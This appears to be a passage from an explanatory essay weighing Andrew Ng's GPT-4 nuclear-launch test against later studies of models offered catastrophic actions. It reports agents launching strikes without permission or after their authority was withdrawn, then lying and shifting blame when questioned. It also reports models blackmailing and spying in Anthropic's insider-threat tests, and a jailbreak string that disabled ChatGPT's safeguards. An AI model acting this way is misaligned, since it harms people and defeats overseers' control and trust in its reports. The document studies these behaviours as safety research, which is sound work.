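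The MIRI researchers conceded less than Barnett wanted. In remarks Barnett quotes, Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and called this an update to some of their models of AI. Soares agreed that one possible argument for pessimism does not apply to language models, namely that an AI might develop with so little exposure to people that humanity would be completely foreign to it. But he did not particularly recall anyone relying on that argument, and said the hard part had always been to make the AI care.

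Yudkowsky did not concede the main question. In May 2024 he added a note to his Outcome Pump story saying it was about the complexity of what a superintelligence must be made to value, and was never about what such a system could not understand. One reader of Barnett's essay thought it implausible to deny that the story was a parable about AI. Yudkowsky also insisted that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions about the world. A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* asked him how he knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them.

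Ng's test bears on whether a model cares about human values or only understands them, because GPT-4 had to choose what to do. Making that choice is closer to caring than giving a correct answer in an ethics quiz would be. People also judge one another's values largely by their conduct. If a model acts on human values in thousands of varied situations, anyone who claims that it understands those values but doesn't care about them needs some evidence for that claim.

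Bengio's statement cites researchers who found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question without its usual restraint, including requests for help with building weapons. Values that a meaningless string can switch off are at least less secure than a decent person's. But the example involves a deliberate attacker and does not show that the model was secretly pursuing other goals.

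Barnett has the stronger historical argument about literal-minded systems, because Soares did present the flooding broom as realistic. MIRI can fairly answer that the distinction between understanding and caring was in print long before GPT-4. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. A year later, he regretted his careless wording but kept his main claim that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend.

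### The named reactions to Ng

Barnett and MIRI were arguing about GPT-4 in general, and neither was responding to Ng. Mowshowitz did criticise Ng by name in *AI #43*, but for arguing that people should worry about present problems before "hypothetical" ones. Mowshowitz noted that even Nora Belrose, who put the chance of humans staying alive and in control at 99%, considered that argument the worst reply to warnings of extinction.

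Some people who share Ng's low opinion of those warnings also criticized his test. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed his X post about it on their podcast on 22 December 2023 (Bender and Hanna, 2023, *AI Hell Freezes Over*). Hanna welcomed his low estimate of the danger but thought he had "very very silly reasons" for it. She objected to his claim that AI systems "already know" they should obey the law, because it credits software with knowledge and intention. Bender said Ng should have disputed the premise that GPT-4 might turn into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a person. She argued that language models are not AGI, so RLHF is irrelevant.

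Their view offers another explanation of why GPT-4 chose an awareness campaign over nuclear war. People who write about cutting emissions often mention awareness campaigns and almost never recommend nuclear war, so a program that imitates their writing will tend to do the same. GPT-4's choice would then be evidence of what is common in its training data but not of its values, and Ng's test cannot rule this out.

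The argument is a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger now than it was in 2023. Whether or not today's models count as AGI, they can finish work that takes a skilled person more than a day, and their developers increasingly let them act without supervision. The argument was also incomplete in 2023. If a developer's program carries out every function call it receives, a call to the launch function has the same effect whether or not the model understands it.

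## Later experiments that offered AI models a catastrophic action

Other researchers have since offered models catastrophic actions, usually in a war game or simulated crisis, and some models often chose nuclear strikes. None of the experiments described here repeats Ng's emissions prompt. Those that give a model a task to finish come closest to testing his claim about innocent goals, while the war games mostly show how far good behaviour like GPT-4's extends to other kinds of situation. In every experiment, as in Ng's test, the model could only write its choice and had no real weapon.

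### GPT-4 and its base model in a war game

Within weeks of Ng's letter, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* on a war game played by GPT-4 and four other models. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries. The countries' histories and goals were loosely based on those of real countries and sometimes conflicted with each other. The researchers told the copies that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that the game was a simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The list of possible actions had 27 entries, from trade agreements and disarmament to a full nuclear attack, which only countries with nuclear weapons could choose.

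Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, one that followed an invasion, and one that followed a cyberattack. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes in their 30 games each. Nuclear strikes made up 0.13% to 0.21% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4's base model, or roughly 20 strikes per game.

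The models had to write out their reasoning before they acted. GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, justified a full nuclear attack on its newly nuclear-armed rival, Purple, as a way to remove the threat and establish Red's dominance. The base model once gave little more than "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a strike.

GPT-4's record supports Ng. In thirty games, it had rivals, conflicting goals and many chances to attack, but it never launched a strike. If the games count as independent trials of the same kind, that result is still compatible with a strike rate of up to 9.5% per game.

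The base model's behavior is harder to reconcile with Ng's explanation that models are clever enough to know people don't want them to hurt anyone. The base model had presumably learned from the same text as GPT-4, so it had the same chance to learn what people want, yet it still launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4's restraint in the game therefore probably came from its later training. The comparison is imperfect because this training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and some of the base model's strikes may have been careless continuations of a war story. Still, a program that only imitates human writing evidently does not avoid nuclear war in every setting.

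Rivera and colleagues included the base model partly because safety training seemed easy to undo. Other researchers reported in December 2023 that they could make GPT-4's safeguards fail, including those around function calls.

### Agents with a task to finish

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to the fear Ng was answering by asking whether a model would do something terrible to complete its task. They gave 12 models the role of an autonomous agent with full authority to decide. Two scenarios concerned war and two concerned a laboratory. In each pair, the agent pursued a gain in one scenario and tried to prevent a loss in the other. The agent chose from a short list of types of action, one of them catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike or human gene-editing. After each choice, a second language model described what happened next and made the situation more stressful.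 The run ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or ran out of rounds.

Xu and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times per model. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%, and 71.8% of these decisions came within ten rounds. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to act in the war scenarios. In those scenarios, models launched more often when trying to prevent a loss, and they often gave this as their reason.

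The instructions encouraged agents to ask permission first, and the answer was always no. Some agents acted without asking, and others acted after the refusal. In further tests, some launched even after a supervisor had withdrawn their authority. These agents had an explicit order not to act, which is clearer than the unspoken rule against harm that Ng relied on.

When Xu and colleagues questioned agents that had acted without permission, many lied about what had happened, most often by blaming another party. Agents that shifted the blame seem to have recognized that people would object to what they did, so a lack of understanding does not explain their actions.

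The war scenarios provide little evidence about how models pursue innocent goals, because force is part of a military agent's job. A laboratory scenario in which the agent is trying to end a plague is much closer to Ng's case, because the goal is plainly good and any harm comes from the means. The two cases still differ greatly. Someone could argue, however wrongly, that a reckless experiment will save more lives than it takes, but killing everyone to cut emissions defeats the purpose of cutting them. A model willing to run the experiment might therefore still never kill everyone to cut emissions.

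Xu and colleagues wrote that agents did these things "without being deliberately induced". Nobody told an agent to launch, but the researchers designed the scenarios so that it could not fully succeed without a trade-off, increased the stress as each scenario went on, and refused every request for permission. They argue that catastrophic risks arise where being helpful conflicts with being harmless, so a test has to create that conflict. They also describe the simulations as highly abstract and not meant to predict real events. This is a good defence of the finding that models can behave this way, but it doesn't make 13% or 99% an estimate of how often a working agent would do so.

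One of their results bears on Ng's expectation that smarter models will be safer. Ordinary language models that reasoned better took catastrophic actions less often, but models that work through a problem at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, took them abnormally often despite their stronger reasoning. This pattern across 12 models from early 2025 or before is weak evidence about today's systems, but it doesn't support the idea that safety rises automatically with intelligence.

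In *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 report, Anthropic tested whether AI models would act as "insider threats" by harming the organisation they worked for or the people in it. One scenario gave a model the chance to let a person die. In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion or error. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

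These results are more relevant to Ng's narrow claim than those of any war game, because nobody asked the models to cause harm and the setting was ordinary work. They show models reasoning toward a harmful act that they apparently understood, which one would not expect from his explanation. But the models in Anthropic's tests faced an obstacle, and in the blackmail experiments they could try to prevent an imminent event. GPT-4 faced no obstacle in Ng's test and could propose a publicity campaign instead. A model that would let one person die might also still refuse to choose human extinction, which is a far more extreme act.

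### Current models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

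At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule escalated it. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession.

News coverage focused on the battlefield weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". King's College London's own summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, notes that full-scale nuclear war was rare. Full-scale war is the outcome that resembles Ng's launch function, and a model deliberately chose it in one game of 21.

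The models gave reasons familiar from the Cold War. Claude argued that a declining power that accepted its losses would set off trouble around the world. GPT-5.2 called a round of nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini threatened an opponent's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together".

None of the models aimed to end humanity, and a critic can fairly point out that choosing a strike in a war game is different from seeking extinction. But the accident whose risk Ng considered "vanishingly small" requires an AI that accepts mass death in pursuit of some other goal, even if it does not seek extinction. Payne's games offer mixed evidence of such acceptance, since the models readily accepted the use of battlefield weapons but nearly always stopped short of total war.

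The game also pushed players towards force, because the side that chose the more forceful action each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The leaders had assigned personalities, and Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a deliberate tool, although the phrase came from the profile Payne had written for its character. It is hard to tell how much of Gemini's recklessness was its own and how much came from playing that character.

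Payne anticipated the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replied that a recognisable setting lets them draw on what they know, and that each model kept its own style when it switched sides. He added that the same briefings produced very different conduct in different models, including some that no Cold War precedent would suggest. These points show that the briefings did not dictate the outcome. However, he ran no games without the briefings, so they may still have made every model more warlike.

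Payne's most useful finding for judging a test like Ng's is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games with no stated time limit, but every time in games with a deadline. Payne suspects that RLHF makes a model very reluctant to use violence, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much more peaceful than it was under a deadline.

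A much larger experiment without a running game found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a real country should do in situations written by experts in international relations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

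Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They conclude that a single run cannot characterise a model, so it would help to know how many attempts Ng made, which he did not report.

They also checked whether the fixed list forced models into choices they would not otherwise make. When they reran a sample with "None of the above" added, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, most of the alternatives models then proposed were close to something already on the list. The fixed list may therefore explain some of the answers, but it does not explain most of them.

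### Why the results differ from Ng's

The experiments differ from Ng's test in several ways at once. The last column below mixes figures for actions, runs, games and answers, so they are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Model's role | Source of pressure | Length | How often it chose the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's test | Assistant | A hint that humans cause emissions | Not stated | Never |
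| Rivera and colleagues | Decision-maker for a country | Seven other countries | 14 days | GPT-4: never; its base model: about 7% of actions |
| Xu and colleagues | Autonomous agent | Rising stress, refused requests | Many rounds | Most models: 13% to 99% of runs |
| Payne | National leader | A rival, and often a deadline | Up to 40 turns | Full-scale war: one deliberate choice in 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a country | A written crisis | One question | Nuclear use: under 2% of answers |

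Playing more turns can by itself greatly increase the chance that a model uses nuclear weapons at least once in a game. Jensen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, while Payne found that it used nuclear weapons in 64% of games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so at least once in 28% of games of that length. Repetition could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it. The rest may come from the rival, the rules, the deadlines or the personalities.

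Prompts that put more pressure on the goal also changed some models' behavior. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some questions saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by just over 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but made no significant difference for the other five models. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding "You should never forget your task" made agents 1.41 to 4.60 times as likely to deceive. Ng varied his prompts, but his letter does not mention any that threatened GPT-4 with failure.

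GPT-4 faced seven adversaries in Rivera and colleagues' war game and launched no nuclear weapons, so an adversary alone is not enough to make a model use them. The war-game setting may matter more, because it makes force a respectable choice. Governments threaten nuclear war to deter their enemies, and strategists have written at length about when to carry out the threat. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they subside, but they did not test this. The launch function in Ng's test offered nuclear war as a climate policy, which no comparable literature supports.

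The clearest evidence about roles comes from Jensen and colleagues, who asked models the same questions but changed the country. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The researchers read a sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The answers were evidently based, at least in part, on predictions of what each country would do. This supports the view that a model in a war game is playing a role, so a strike in such a game is poor evidence of what the model would do as a climate adviser. It is better evidence of what a model would do if deployed in a similar role, because developers also assign roles to real agents by describing them in a prompt.
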